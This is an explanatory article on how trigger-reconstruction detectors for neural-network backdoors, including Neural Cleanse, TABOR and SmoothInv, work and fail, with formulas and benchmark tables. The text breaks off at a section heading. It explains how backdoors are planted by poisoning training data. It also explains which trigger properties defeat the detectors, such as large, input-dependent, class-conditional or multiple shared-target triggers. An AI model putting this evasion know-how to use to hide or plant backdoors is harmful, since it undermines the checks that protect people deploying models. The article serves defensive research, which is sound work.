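# How trigger-reconstruction detectors for neural-network backdoors fail, and how they have been repaired

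## Backdoors and how a detector reconstructs their triggers

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model works as its user expects. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts defences into several classes, including cleaning the training data, inspecting the finished model and trigger reconstruction. A trigger-reconstruction detector searches a finished model for a pattern that would act as a trigger, then uses the result to judge whether the model is clean. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first such detector, and many later ones are modifications of it.

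One of Wang and colleagues' test models sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. They stamped a white 4-by-4-pixel square on the bottom right corner of some training images, relabelled those images as one chosen sign, and trained the model on these and the unaltered images. The model classified 96.51% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 96.83% for an otherwise identical model trained on clean data. When the square was added to test images, the model assigned 97.40% of them to the chosen class, known as the backdoor's target class, whatever sign they showed. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

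Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the backdoor attack in *BadNets* and showed why the usual acceptance test cannot catch it. A buyer checks a model's accuracy on held-out images, but those images don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model passes. The paper's backdoored network for US road signs averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Gu et al. also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

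Triggers resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an untampered model gets them wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that an adversarial alteration works only on the image it was made for, while a trigger works on any image that carries it. This distinction doesn't always hold, because researchers have also found single alterations that fool an untampered model on many images.

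Gu and colleagues considered that an attacker might plant a backdoor when a customer hires an outside firm to train a model, or when the customer downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task. Adapting the model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When they retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, the network scored 74.9% on plain images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

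In the TrojAI programme, the US intelligence research agency IARPA contracted teams to build backdoor detectors, and NIST ran the detectors on hidden sets of models. From 2020 on, the programme's testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) list two more kinds of possible attacker: employees with access to the training system, and outsiders who slip altered material into the web data that large models learn from. They also write that nobody is yet seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Detection rates in this field therefore describe backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and nobody knows how closely those resemble a real attacker's work.

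### What the defender has to work with

Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean inputs, and enough computing power to run and modify the network. The defender doesn't have the trigger, and usually doesn't have the training images that carried it. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because a full-colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels in one fixed corner can take more than 10^115 forms.

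A defender who has the network can use gradient descent to search for a working trigger. The defender calculates which small change to each pixel would push the output towards a given class, makes those changes, and repeats. This search is called trigger inversion, and the pattern it returns is called the reconstructed trigger, whether or not anybody planted it.

Some detectors screen inputs for triggers while the model is in service. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a successor to Neural Cleanse, treats this as a separate task and gives STRIP and SentiNet as examples. STRIP blends an incoming image with other images and measures how much the prediction varies. If the prediction hardly changes, a trigger is probably overriding the rest of the image. SentiNet finds the region of the image that contributed most to the classification and looks for the trigger there. Both methods judge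 one input at a time. Neither helps someone decide whether to accept a model before it is deployed, because that person has no triggered input to screen.

Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches by using their reconstructed triggers to filter incoming images. The filter measures the activity of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that react most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, it let through fewer than 1.63% of triggered images on the four models they had backdoored with the BadNets method, but 4.3% and 28.5% on two models that other researchers had backdoored with a different method.

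### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse measures, for each class, the smallest change that sends all inputs to that class, and looks for a class where this change is suspiciously small. In a clean sign classifier, getting every sign classified as "no entry" takes a large change, because the change has to override what the picture shows. If somebody has planted a backdoor with "no entry" as its target, a trigger such as a small white square is enough. The smallest sufficient change for the target class therefore cannot be larger than the trigger, which an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed keeps small. For every other class, it should be much larger.

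To measure it, Wang and colleagues first write down what adding a trigger to an image x means:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here Δ is the pattern, a full image of colour values, and m is the mask, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0, takes the pattern's value where m is 1, and is a mix of the two in between. For example, a pixel of brightness 40, with a pattern value of 255 and a mask value of 0.25, becomes about 94. The attacker's white square needs only mask values of 0 and 1, but the search allows values in between because gradient descent adjusts the mask in small steps, which would be impossible if each value had to be 0 or 1.

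The search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. In the first term, f is the model, y_t is the class under test, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is small when the model gives y_t a high probability. The second term is a penalty on size. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which here is just the sum of all its values, so a solid 4-by-4 square has size 16. The number λ sets how much size counts against success.

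The penalty makes the search informative. Without it, the search could set the mask to 1 everywhere and use a picture of a "no entry" sign as the pattern. Any competent classifier, backdoored or not, would then assign every image to the class "no entry". If the penalty is too heavy, however, the mask shrinks until the pattern no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the pattern keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to the class under test.

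Each search covers one class, so the sign model needs 43 searches, and the total time grows with the number of classes. For a face recogniser with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the full scan took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours. The ranking of classes by mask size stabilises within about a dozen steps, so they could stop the searches early and finish only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random to show the normal size. The backdoored class's score barely changed, from 3.91 to 3.92.

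Guo and colleagues point out that in practice the search always returns something, even for a clean class, where ideally it would return nothing. The error of a deep network, as a function of mask and pattern, has many local minima, where no small step brings an improvement, and the descent settles in one of them whatever the class. A reconstructed trigger is therefore not evidence of a backdoor in itself. The detector has to compare its size with the sizes of the triggers reconstructed for the other classes.

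### The outlier test

Suppose a model has ten classes and the ten searches return masks of the following sizes.

| Mask size | 16 | 88 | 92 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 101 | 104 | 108 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median | 82.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The median lies halfway between 97 and 100, at 98.5, and the second row gives each size's distance from it. Sorted, the two middle distances are 5.5 and 6.5, so the median distance is 6. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely the sizes normally scatter. Neural Cleanse multiplies it by 1.4826, the factor that makes the MAD agree with the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve, and gets 8.9. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this figure:

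anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The mask of size 16 has an index of 82.5 / 8.9, or about 9.3. Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so here they would flag any class with a mask smaller than about 81. The largest mask, 112, has an index of 1.5. Its class would not be flagged even if the index were 5, because an unusually large mask only means that the class is hard to reach.

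The test uses medians because an outlier can distort the ordinary mean and standard deviation enough to escape detection. Here, the single small mask lowers the mean to 91.3 and raises the standard deviation to 26, so it lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. With ten values, no single outlier could be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it was. The small mask barely changes the median and the MAD.

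*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) defines a whole model's index as the index of its smallest mask. It states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, and Wang and colleagues read an index above 3 as a probability of over 99.7%. Both readings are wrong, because these percentages describe how rarely a class without a backdoor would have an index that high. On a bell curve, for example, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the middle. The probability that a model with a high index has a backdoor also depends on how many classes were tested and how common backdoors are among the models one receives.

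### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They had backdoored four themselves: the traffic-sign recogniser, a handwritten-digit recogniser and two face recognisers. Each of these used a white square covering roughly 1% of the image as its trigger. The other two models were face recognisers from the researchers who developed Trojan Attack, a second backdoor method that designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

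All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean versions had one below 2. In each backdoored model, the target class had a smaller mask than any of the clean classes. This is a good first result, but the sample is small. Detecting six out of six doesn't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the method misses more than a third of such backdoors. There were also only five clean networks, because the two Trojan Attack models share one clean original.

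In four of the six models, the test flagged only the target class. It also flagged 23 clean classes in the face recogniser with 1,283 people, and one in a Trojan Attack model. If the values were normally distributed, about 29 of 1,283 would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, so 23 is unremarkable, though it is odd that the clean version of the same model had none. Wang and colleagues do not think the extra flags matter much. They argue that inputs really are easier to push into those classes than into the rest, which is useful to know, and that patching them along with the target reduces accuracy only a little. That is a reasonable answer for someone who already knows the model is backdoored and wants to repair it, but it would not help someone who had rejected a clean model because of such a flag.

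The search recovered the traffic-sign stamp very closely. The reconstructed mask had size 14.71, against 16 for the actual white square, and both sat in the same corner. For the digits, the sizes were 12.00 and 16. The gap was wider in the second face recogniser, which had 65 people and larger pictures, where the mask had size 171.11 and the stamp 576. In the Trojan Attack models, the search returned a different pattern, in a different part of the image and far smaller than the original (311.24 against 3,481 for the square). Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for the mismatch. A network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the stamp, so the pattern that works best on it may differ from the one the attacker used. The size penalty also removes every pixel the backdoor doesn't need. The mismatch is harmless or even helpful for detection, but it matters more when the defender uses the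 reconstructed trigger to remove the backdoor.

### What the method takes for granted

The procedure works if the backdoor has a certain form. Five assumptions are built into it, each at an identifiable place.

- The trigger is small. The outlier test reacts only to a mask well below the others, so a trigger about as large as the masks of the clean classes disappears among them, as Wang and colleagues found when they enlarged the white square.
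- The trigger is fixed. The search fits a single mask and a single pattern to all the clean images together, which leaves no room for a trigger that moves about or changes with the input. NIST notes that trigger reconstruction generally depends on this.
- A mask and a pattern can express the trigger. The formula for x′ mixes each pixel with a preset colour. A photo filter that tints the whole picture, one of the triggers in the TrojAI tests, computes the new colour from the old one instead, and no single pattern reproduces that for every image.
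- The trigger works on inputs from every class. The search demands a pattern that converts more than 99% of clean images, drawn from all classes. Reese and colleagues describe "class-conditional" triggers that act on one victim class, meaning a class whose inputs the trigger sends to the target, and leave the rest alone.
- Few classes are targets. The median and the MAD describe the clean classes only as long as those are a clear majority, and on the traffic signs the test became unreliable well before half the classes had backdoors.

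Wang and colleagues justify the first and last of these assumptions by arguing that attackers want to avoid discovery, and that large triggers are conspicuous and each additional backdoor adds to the risk. They also tested backdoors that violate several of the assumptions. For a backdoor with a single victim class, they proposed running a separate search for every pair of victim and target classes. This worked on handwritten digits, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

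### Three ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a clean model, or a clean class in a backdoored model, that the detector reports as backdoored. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major issue throughout TrojAI. A model that consistently misclassifies inputs from some class because of poor training can look much like a backdoored one, so the testers had to build accurate models to keep detectors from picking up ordinary mistakes.

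A miss is a backdoored model that the detector reports as clean. Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor at either stage. The search may settle on a larger pattern instead of the planted trigger, or it may find the trigger but return a mask that does not stand out from the others.

The detector can also correctly flag a model as backdoored but misidentify the backdoor. Suppose the white square makes the model classify every sign as "no entry", and the detector reports a backdoor whose target is "roundabout". The verdict "backdoored" is correct only by luck. Guo and colleagues grade this outcome separately from a correct detection because it can lead an analyst to take the wrong action, such as patching a class that nobody attacked. They also distinguish a subtler error, in which the detector names the right class but returns a pattern that hardly overlaps the planted one. A benchmark that scores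 only the verdict of clean or backdoored counts both outcomes as successes.

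## When the search returns a pattern nobody planted

Neural Cleanse returns a pattern for every class, even on a clean model, because its search can stop in any of many local minima. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the network's error being non-convex. If it were convex, every descent would reach the same minimum error.

The search can settle on an arbitrary pattern, and that pattern works because many patterns, including some much smaller than the whole image, can push inputs into a class even though no attacker planted them.

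On a clean model, every reconstructed trigger is false because nobody planted one. On a backdoored model, Guo and colleagues also count a pattern as false if it belongs to the wrong class or barely overlaps the planted trigger. If one false trigger is much smaller than the rest, the outlier test flags a clean class. If several are about as small as the planted trigger, the planted one no longer stands out.

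### What the false triggers looked like

Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier and ran the search on both. Many false triggers were very large or consisted of pixels scattered across the image. Some of the excess size is unsurprising, because the objective given for this study has no size penalty. The large triggers usually didn't overlap the planted one. When pasted onto clean images, the false triggers did make the models misclassify some of them.

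Other false triggers were compact and about as large as a real one, but they lay on the traffic sign. Guo and colleagues assume that an attacker puts the trigger in a corner of the image, so they concluded that nobody could have planted these. A sticker over the number on a speed-limit sign would confuse human readers too.

The search also returned patterns that covered the planted trigger and extended past its edges. These patterns identify the right class, so they don't make the verdict wrong, but they mislead an analyst who wants to know what the trigger looks like.

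### Four penalties

TABOR keeps the search from Neural Cleanse but replaces its single size penalty with four penalties, each meant to make one kind of unwanted pattern more costly:

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

As before, m is the mask, Δ is the pattern, x′ is the image with the pattern added, and ℓ is small when the model f assigns x′ to the class under test, y_t.

R₁ penalises size:

R₁ = λ₁ · E(m) + λ₂ · E(Δ′), where Δ′ = (1 − m) · Δ

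E is the elastic net, which adds a term based on the squares of the values to the plain sum that Neural Cleanse uses. Δ′ is the part of the pattern that the mask hides. Where the mask is 0, the search can set the pattern's colour to zero without changing the image. Where the mask is 1, Δ′ is already zero. The penalty on Δ′ therefore affects only partly transparent pixels, which pushes the mask towards 0 or 1 at each pixel.

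R₂ penalises scattered patterns. It applies a roughness measure s to the mask and to Δ′, with weights λ₃ and λ₄. For the mask, the measure is

s(m) = Σ (m_{i,j} − m_{i,j+1})² + Σ (m_{i,j} − m_{i+1,j})²

which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A solid 4-by-4 square in the corner of an image has eight pixel edges where the mask drops from 1 to 0, so s is 8. Sixteen isolated pixels have four such edges each, so s is 64. Both masks have size 16, and the penalty in Neural Cleanse treats them as equal. The same square in the middle of the image would have s = 16, because all four of its sides are exposed, so the measure also slightly favours corners. The idea is still in use. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), on a European Space Agency competition to reconstruct triggers, describes a one-dimensional version that penalises abrupt changes between adjacent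 time steps.

R₃ deals with patterns that cover the object:

R₃ = λ₅ · ℓ(y_true, f(x · (1 − m)))

Here the detector blanks out the area under the mask and checks whether the model still recognises the object. If the model still gives the correct sign a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the mask has covered the sign and the probability falls to 0.05, the loss is 3.0. The formula does not include the mask's position, so it is more lenient than the assumption behind it. A trigger in the middle of the picture is not penalised as long as the object remains recognisable.

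R₄ is meant to trim patterns that spill over the planted trigger. Guo and colleagues derive it from explanation methods, which look for the smallest set of pixels that is enough to produce a model's decision. In principle, one could paste the reconstructed trigger onto many images, find the decisive pixels in each, and keep those that recur in most of them. To avoid doing this separately, Guo and colleagues build the idea into the search by using the mask itself as the set of decisive pixels. Multiplying the altered image by the mask gives

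x′ · m = x · (1 − m) · m + m · Δ · m

If every mask value is 0 or 1, then (1 − m) · m is 0 and m · m is just m. Only m · Δ remains, which is the trigger on an empty background. The penalty is therefore

R₄ = λ₆ · ℓ(y_t, f(m · Δ))

and it is low when the model assigns the trigger alone to the class under test. During the search, the mask also takes values in between, so the simplification is only approximate. At a mask value of 0.5, for example, a quarter of the original pixel is still there.

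R₄ does not make a pattern smaller by itself, since superfluous pixels don't raise it. The size penalty has to remove them, while R₄ ensures that the classifier assigns the remaining pixels to the class under test even without the rest of the image. R₄ also can't reject a pattern that simply looks like that class, because any good classifier would recognise the pattern on its own.

TABOR's penalties have six weights, λ₁ to λ₆, which start small. After each round, TABOR pastes the current pattern onto clean images and measures the share that the model misclassifies. If that share reaches a threshold, TABOR multiplies all six weights by a fixed factor, and otherwise it divides them by that factor. It stops when the penalties no longer change noticeably between rounds. Because the weights rise and fall together, their ratios are fixed by their starting values, which Guo and colleagues set separately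 for each kind of image. The weight on mask size, for instance, starts a thousand times higher for large photographs than for traffic signs. On one traffic-sign model, they tried every combination of two starting values per weight and found almost no effect on detection.

### A score to replace mask size

Even with the penalties, the search still returns a pattern for every class. TABOR therefore also changes what goes into the outlier test. Instead of the mask size, it uses the score

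A = log(size) + log(roughness) − log(a_att) − log(a_crop) − log(a_exp)

Size is the fraction of the image's pixels that the pattern covers. Roughness is the measure s applied to the pattern's pixels, scaled by the image's dimensions. a_att is the share of clean images that the pattern causes the model to misclassify, a_crop is the model's accuracy when the pattern's area is blank, and a_exp is its accuracy on the decisive pixels alone. A planted trigger should have a low score.

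Suppose two searches on 32-by-32 images each return a pattern of 64 solid pixels. Neural Cleanse would rank them equally. The first is an 8-by-8 square in a corner, with success rates of 99%, 95% and 98% and a score of −6.8. The second is 64 isolated pixels, with success rates of 99%, 90% and 20% and a score of −2.4. Most of the gap in scores comes from the second pattern's roughness and its failure to work alone.

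The printed formula counts a pixel only if mask times pattern is greater than zero, so a black pixel with the value 0 would not count. Half of the planted triggers in the ImageNet tests were black squares, so the score depends on how the software encodes colour.

### Results on traffic signs and photographs

Guo and colleagues used the BadNets method to backdoor 20 traffic-sign models and 20 models trained on 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each trigger was a plain square or the Firefox logo, placed in a corner of the image. Triggers were 6 to 14 pixels wide on the 32-pixel-wide sign images and 20 to 100 pixels wide on the 224-pixel-wide photographs. The experiment also included one clean model for each dataset.

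The reconstructed triggers were compared with the planted ones using precision (the share of the reconstructed area that lies on the planted trigger), recall (the share of the planted trigger that the search recovered) and F1 (their harmonic mean).

| Planted trigger | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs: white square, 8×8, bottom right | Neural Cleanse | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
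| | TABOR | 0.948 | 0.984 | 0.966 |
| ImageNet: black square, 60×60, top left | Neural Cleanse | 0.670 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| | TABOR | 0.997 | 0.932 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet: Firefox logo, 20×20, bottom left | Neural Cleanse | 1.000 | 0.135 | 0.239 |
| | TABOR | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

The last row is an exception, as TABOR's F1 was higher on 37 of the 40 models. But less than 5% of TABOR's pattern lay on the logo, so by Guo and colleagues' definition this was a false trigger. They still graded the case as a successful detection because the class was right. TABOR generally did much worse on logos than on squares, and on ImageNet it never recovered more than 27.1% of a logo.

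The results on photographs also don't fit the observation that reconstructed triggers extend beyond the planted ones. Wherever precision and recall allow a size comparison, the pattern from Neural Cleanse was less than a fifth as large as the planted trigger. TABOR matched the 60-by-60 square better by filling in missing area rather than trimming excess, possibly because its roughness penalty favours solid shapes.

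The detection results differed even more than the reconstructions. Among the 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, Neural Cleanse identified the correct target class for 5, flagged only wrong classes for 1, and missed the backdoor in 14. Among the 20 backdoored ImageNet models, it identified the correct class for 2 and missed the backdoor in 18. It also wrongly flagged the clean traffic-sign model. TABOR identified the correct class for all 40 backdoored models and flagged neither of the two clean ones.

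### How much each change contributes

The 2019 experiments changed the search and the score together, so they can't show which of the two helped. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the conference version of the work, added a test that separates them. They also simplified the method considerably. Of the four penalties, only the one on size survived. A separate pruning step took over the job of R₄: once the search has finished, it looks for the smallest part of the pattern that still sends the altered images to the class under test. The new score is

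A = log((|m| − |m̂|) / d²) − log(a_att)

where m̂ is the pruned mask and d is the image's width. It rests on two observations: false triggers lose more of their area in the pruning, and they succeed on fewer images.

The test covered 20 backdoored models on each of five datasets. The table shows the number of models for which each method flagged the right class, even if it also flagged others. The middle column shows results for the original Neural Cleanse search combined with the new score.

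| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse search, new score | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Faces (LFW) | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 54 | 82 | 100 |

The new score alone accounts for 28 of the 46 additional detections, and for 13 of the 18 on ImageNet. So in many of the models that Neural Cleanse missed, its search had already found a usable pattern, but comparing mask sizes failed to pick it out.

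There is much less evidence for the individual penalties, and Guo and colleagues left testing each one to future work. They defend the elastic net by saying that it produces sparser masks than a plain sum when images are large, but this is doubtful. Four solid pixels and sixteen pixels at quarter strength both add up to 4, but their squares add up to 4 and 1, so the squared term favours the fainter, wider mask. *TIJO* (2023), which applies trigger inversion to models that take images and text together, found that stronger penalties tended to worsen detection, and its final method uses none.

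### False alarms on clean models

TABOR sometimes flags extra classes in a backdoored model. In the 2020 tests, it did so in 11 of the 100 models, including 5 of the 20 traffic-sign models. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since missing a real backdoor is worse and patching an extra class takes fewer than ten rounds of training. But a detector that flags clean classes in backdoored models will probably flag some in clean models too.

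Their experiments could hardly have revealed this, because each dataset had only one clean model. TABOR cleared all five, but at 95% confidence its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. The result for the baseline, Neural Cleanse, is also uncertain. The 2020 paper reports that it raised a false alarm on the clean ImageNet model, whereas the 2019 paper graded its verdict there as correct.

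*MM-BD*, by a different team (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), tested both detectors on 100 clean models: 30 each for traffic signs and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 10 for TinyImageNet. TABOR correctly judged 55 of them clean and Neural Cleanse 56, so on this evidence the repair did not reduce false alarms overall. TABOR did better on CIFAR-10, with 21 against 17, and worse on traffic signs, with 17 against 20.

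TABOR also did worse than Neural Cleanse on the kind of trigger it was designed for. With small BadNets patches that worked on every class, TABOR correctly identified 73.3% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100, while Neural Cleanse identified 96.7% and 93.3%. TABOR was much better at finding a faint, noisy patch blended into CIFAR-10 images (86.7% against 33.3%). *MM-BD* attributes TABOR's weak overall performance to its extra constraints on the trigger's shape or colour.

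This comparison also has weaknesses. It comes from the developers of a competing detector, who gave both methods very few clean images, ten per class for CIFAR-10 and one per class elsewhere. Their version of TABOR ran about five times faster than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, whereas Guo and colleagues describe it as two to three times slower, so the implementations probably differ. Still, finding 45 false alarms in 100 clean models is far better evidence than finding none in five.

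*TIJO* found the same problem in models that combine images and text. Some reconstructed triggers also changed the output of clean models, and when the search covered both kinds of input, a trigger's success rate was almost useless for telling clean models from backdoored ones. The lowest error the search reached distinguished them better.

### Triggers outside the corner, and triggers that share a target

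The penalties rest on assumptions about what attackers do. Guo and colleagues limited their 2019 study to geometric shapes and common symbols in image corners, and excluded irregular triggers such as watermarks. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) classes TABOR among the detectors that depend on assumptions about what a trigger looks like. The best-known physical trigger, the Post-it note on a stop sign, was stuck to the sign itself. R₃ might well give it a low penalty, since the sign would still be legible with that patch blanked out, but Guo and colleagues did not test such a case.

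Guo and colleagues did test one watermark in 2020, on a face recogniser backdoored with the Trojan Attack method. Both TABOR and Neural Cleanse flagged only the right class, though the reconstructed trigger resembled the original only loosely. They concede that an attacker could escape detection by violating their assumptions. Their fallback is to combine the original search with the new score, a combination that found 82 of the 100 backdoors.

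They also planted two triggers in the same model. When the triggers had different target classes, TABOR found both and flagged no other class on either the sign data or ImageNet. Neural Cleanse flagged three classes on ImageNet, all wrong.

When both triggers led to the same class, each detector correctly flagged the model as backdoored but recovered only one of the triggers. The procedure makes this likely, because it runs one search per class and each search returns one mask. Guo and colleagues suggest that one trigger is easier to find than the other. An analyst who removes the reported trigger may therefore leave the other working.

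To look for the second trigger, Guo and colleagues retrained each model to ignore the first and then searched again. TABOR then found the second trigger in the traffic-sign model but not in the ImageNet model, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither. Reese and colleagues still list several triggers with a shared target among the cases where trigger inversion can be difficult in the TrojAI final report.

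## When the search fails to reach the real trigger

TABOR's penalties steer the search away from patterns that an attacker is unlikely to have planted, but they can't help if the search stops before it gets near the planted trigger.

Part of the problem is the formula for adding a trigger, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, which multiplies the pattern Δ by the mask m. The gradient for the pattern is proportional to m, so where the mask is close to 0, it gives almost no information about which colour would work. The gradient for the mask is proportional to Δ − x, so where the pattern happens to match the image, it doesn't show whether the pixel matters. A poor value of one variable can therefore keep the other from improving.

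Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), blame this product for the local minima where Neural Cleanse gets stuck. They plotted the loss along two random directions around the best trigger and found several separate dips. The plot is only illustrative, since it shows a two-dimensional slice of a space with thousands of dimensions.

Tao and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse makes small changes to many pixels. On a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, its pattern for getting planes classified as dogs altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, many of them by less than a tenth of the way to the pattern's colour, and worked on 66% of the images. Some of these faint changes contributed to the pattern's success. When they deleted the weakest changes step by step, the success rate began to fall quickly at about 150 pixels.

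### Searching without a mask

Tao and colleagues drop the mask and search directly for the change to each pixel:

x′ = clip(x + 255 · s(b_p) − 255 · s(b_n)), where s(b) = ½ (tanh(b) + 1)

Here b_p controls how much brighter a colour value gets and b_n how much darker, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 255. Both variables can be any number, but s(b) always lies between 0 and 1. At b = −3, the change is 0.6 brightness levels, and at b = 3 it is 254. Beyond these points s(b) is nearly flat, so the search tends to settle on either no change or the maximum change.

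With two curves, a pixel stays unchanged when both variables are strongly negative. A single curve running from the largest decrease to the largest increase would not work as well, because "no change" would lie on its steepest part, where the search is unlikely to settle.

The search minimises

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + α · Σ [max s(b_p/10) + max s(b_n/10)]

The sum runs over all pixels, and each maximum is taken over the three colour channels, so changing all three adds no more to the penalty than changing only the one that changes most. Dividing by 10 makes the penalty's slope gentler. The search adjusts α according to the success rate, as Neural Cleanse does with λ.

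On a clean ImageNet classifier, Tao and colleagues compared the two searches on eight pairs of victim and target classes. These are the averages:

| | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 26,473 | 578 |
| Success rate on unseen images | 42.3% | 62.3% |
| Minutes per trigger | 9.2 | 4.3 |

Comparing pixel counts favors the new method, because the size penalty in Neural Cleanse barely penalizes faint pixels. The success rate and running time don't have this bias. Across all class pairs on CIFAR-10, the new method's triggers worked on 78.2% of images, compared with 65.5% for those from Neural Cleanse.

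These models were clean, so the comparison shows a better search but not necessarily a better detector. The search may find smaller patterns for the clean classes as well as for the target class, and detection depends on the difference in size between them.

The direct evidence on detection is more modest. Tao and colleagues added their search to K-Arm, a scanner that concentrates on the classes whose triggers are shrinking fastest, and ran it on 300 TrojAI models. Accuracy rose by 2%, from close to 90%. They also tested four models with a WaNet backdoor, whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. The anomaly index (1.03 to 1.74 before the change) rose to between 2.25 and 3.15, passing the threshold of 2 in all four. Because all four models were backdoored, this result doesn't measure false alarms.

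Tao and colleagues also report that the search needs the full tanh formula to find injected triggers. Replacing the tanh curve with a clipped straight line makes the search faster and works just as well on clean models. They suspect that backdoored models respond less linearly to their input, so the search needs a smoother function to escape local minima.

A search that would eventually succeed can stop too soon. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the reconstructed trigger for the target class was larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round of a K-Arm scan. Neural Cleanse's shortcut of ending most searches early could easily have discarded this class. Another TrojAI method, TopoTrigger, repeats the search and rewards triggers that differ from earlier ones, so it has several chances to find the planted trigger.

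### Smoothing the classifier

Changing the variables leaves the network itself as irregular as before. Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), smooth the network's output instead. Their method, SmoothInv, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the predictions:

G(x) = (1/N) · Σ f(x + δ_i)

Each δ_i is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise, and N is 40. An alteration that depends on exact pixel values loses its effect under the noise, while a trigger that survives the noise still raises the average. The gradient of G should therefore point towards the trigger more clearly than the gradient of f does.

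SmoothInv starts from one clean image x and searches for the change p that makes G(x + p) most confident in the class under test. It caps the L2 norm of p at a fixed limit ε and uses no mask or size penalty.

Sun and Kolter tested four backdoored classifiers: a TrojAI model with a polygon trigger, a two-class model with a 30-by-30-pixel square trigger, and two ImageNet models with triggers of nine pixels and one pixel. They gave every method a single image and the correct target class, then measured how often the resulting pattern worked on other images.

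| Pattern | Polygon | Square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100.0% | 54.0% | 99.3% | 79.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tao and colleagues' search | 10.8% | 24.0% | 30.8% | 43.2% |
| SmoothInv's search without smoothing | 36.0% | 54.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| SmoothInv | 88.0% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Neural Cleanse was at a disadvantage here because its search relies on many images to rule out patterns that work on only one. Compared with the fairer baseline in the fourth row, smoothing helped most with the polygon and the square, while the plain search already did well on the two tiny triggers. Sun and Kolter also tried eight combinations of noise level and size limit for each starting image and kept the one with the highest success rate.

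A second version of SmoothInv cleans the noisy images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying them. It did worse on all four classifiers. Sun and Kolter attribute this to the cleaning step, which makes the planted triggers less effective and so leaves the search less to find.

A search can find a pattern with a high success rate without recovering the planted trigger. The planted square worked on 54% of images and SmoothInv's pattern on 88%, so the pattern must have exploited more than the square's effect. The match was closer for the nine-pixel and one-pixel triggers, and the pattern appeared in the top left of the image, where the planted trigger had been.

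Because every change has the same size limit, SmoothInv can't identify the target class by comparing sizes. Sun and Kolter instead check whether a pattern made from one image also works on others. On all four classifiers, only patterns for the target class reliably worked on other images. Sun and Kolter left detecting whether a model is backdoored to future work, so the method has no measured false-alarm rate.

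### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

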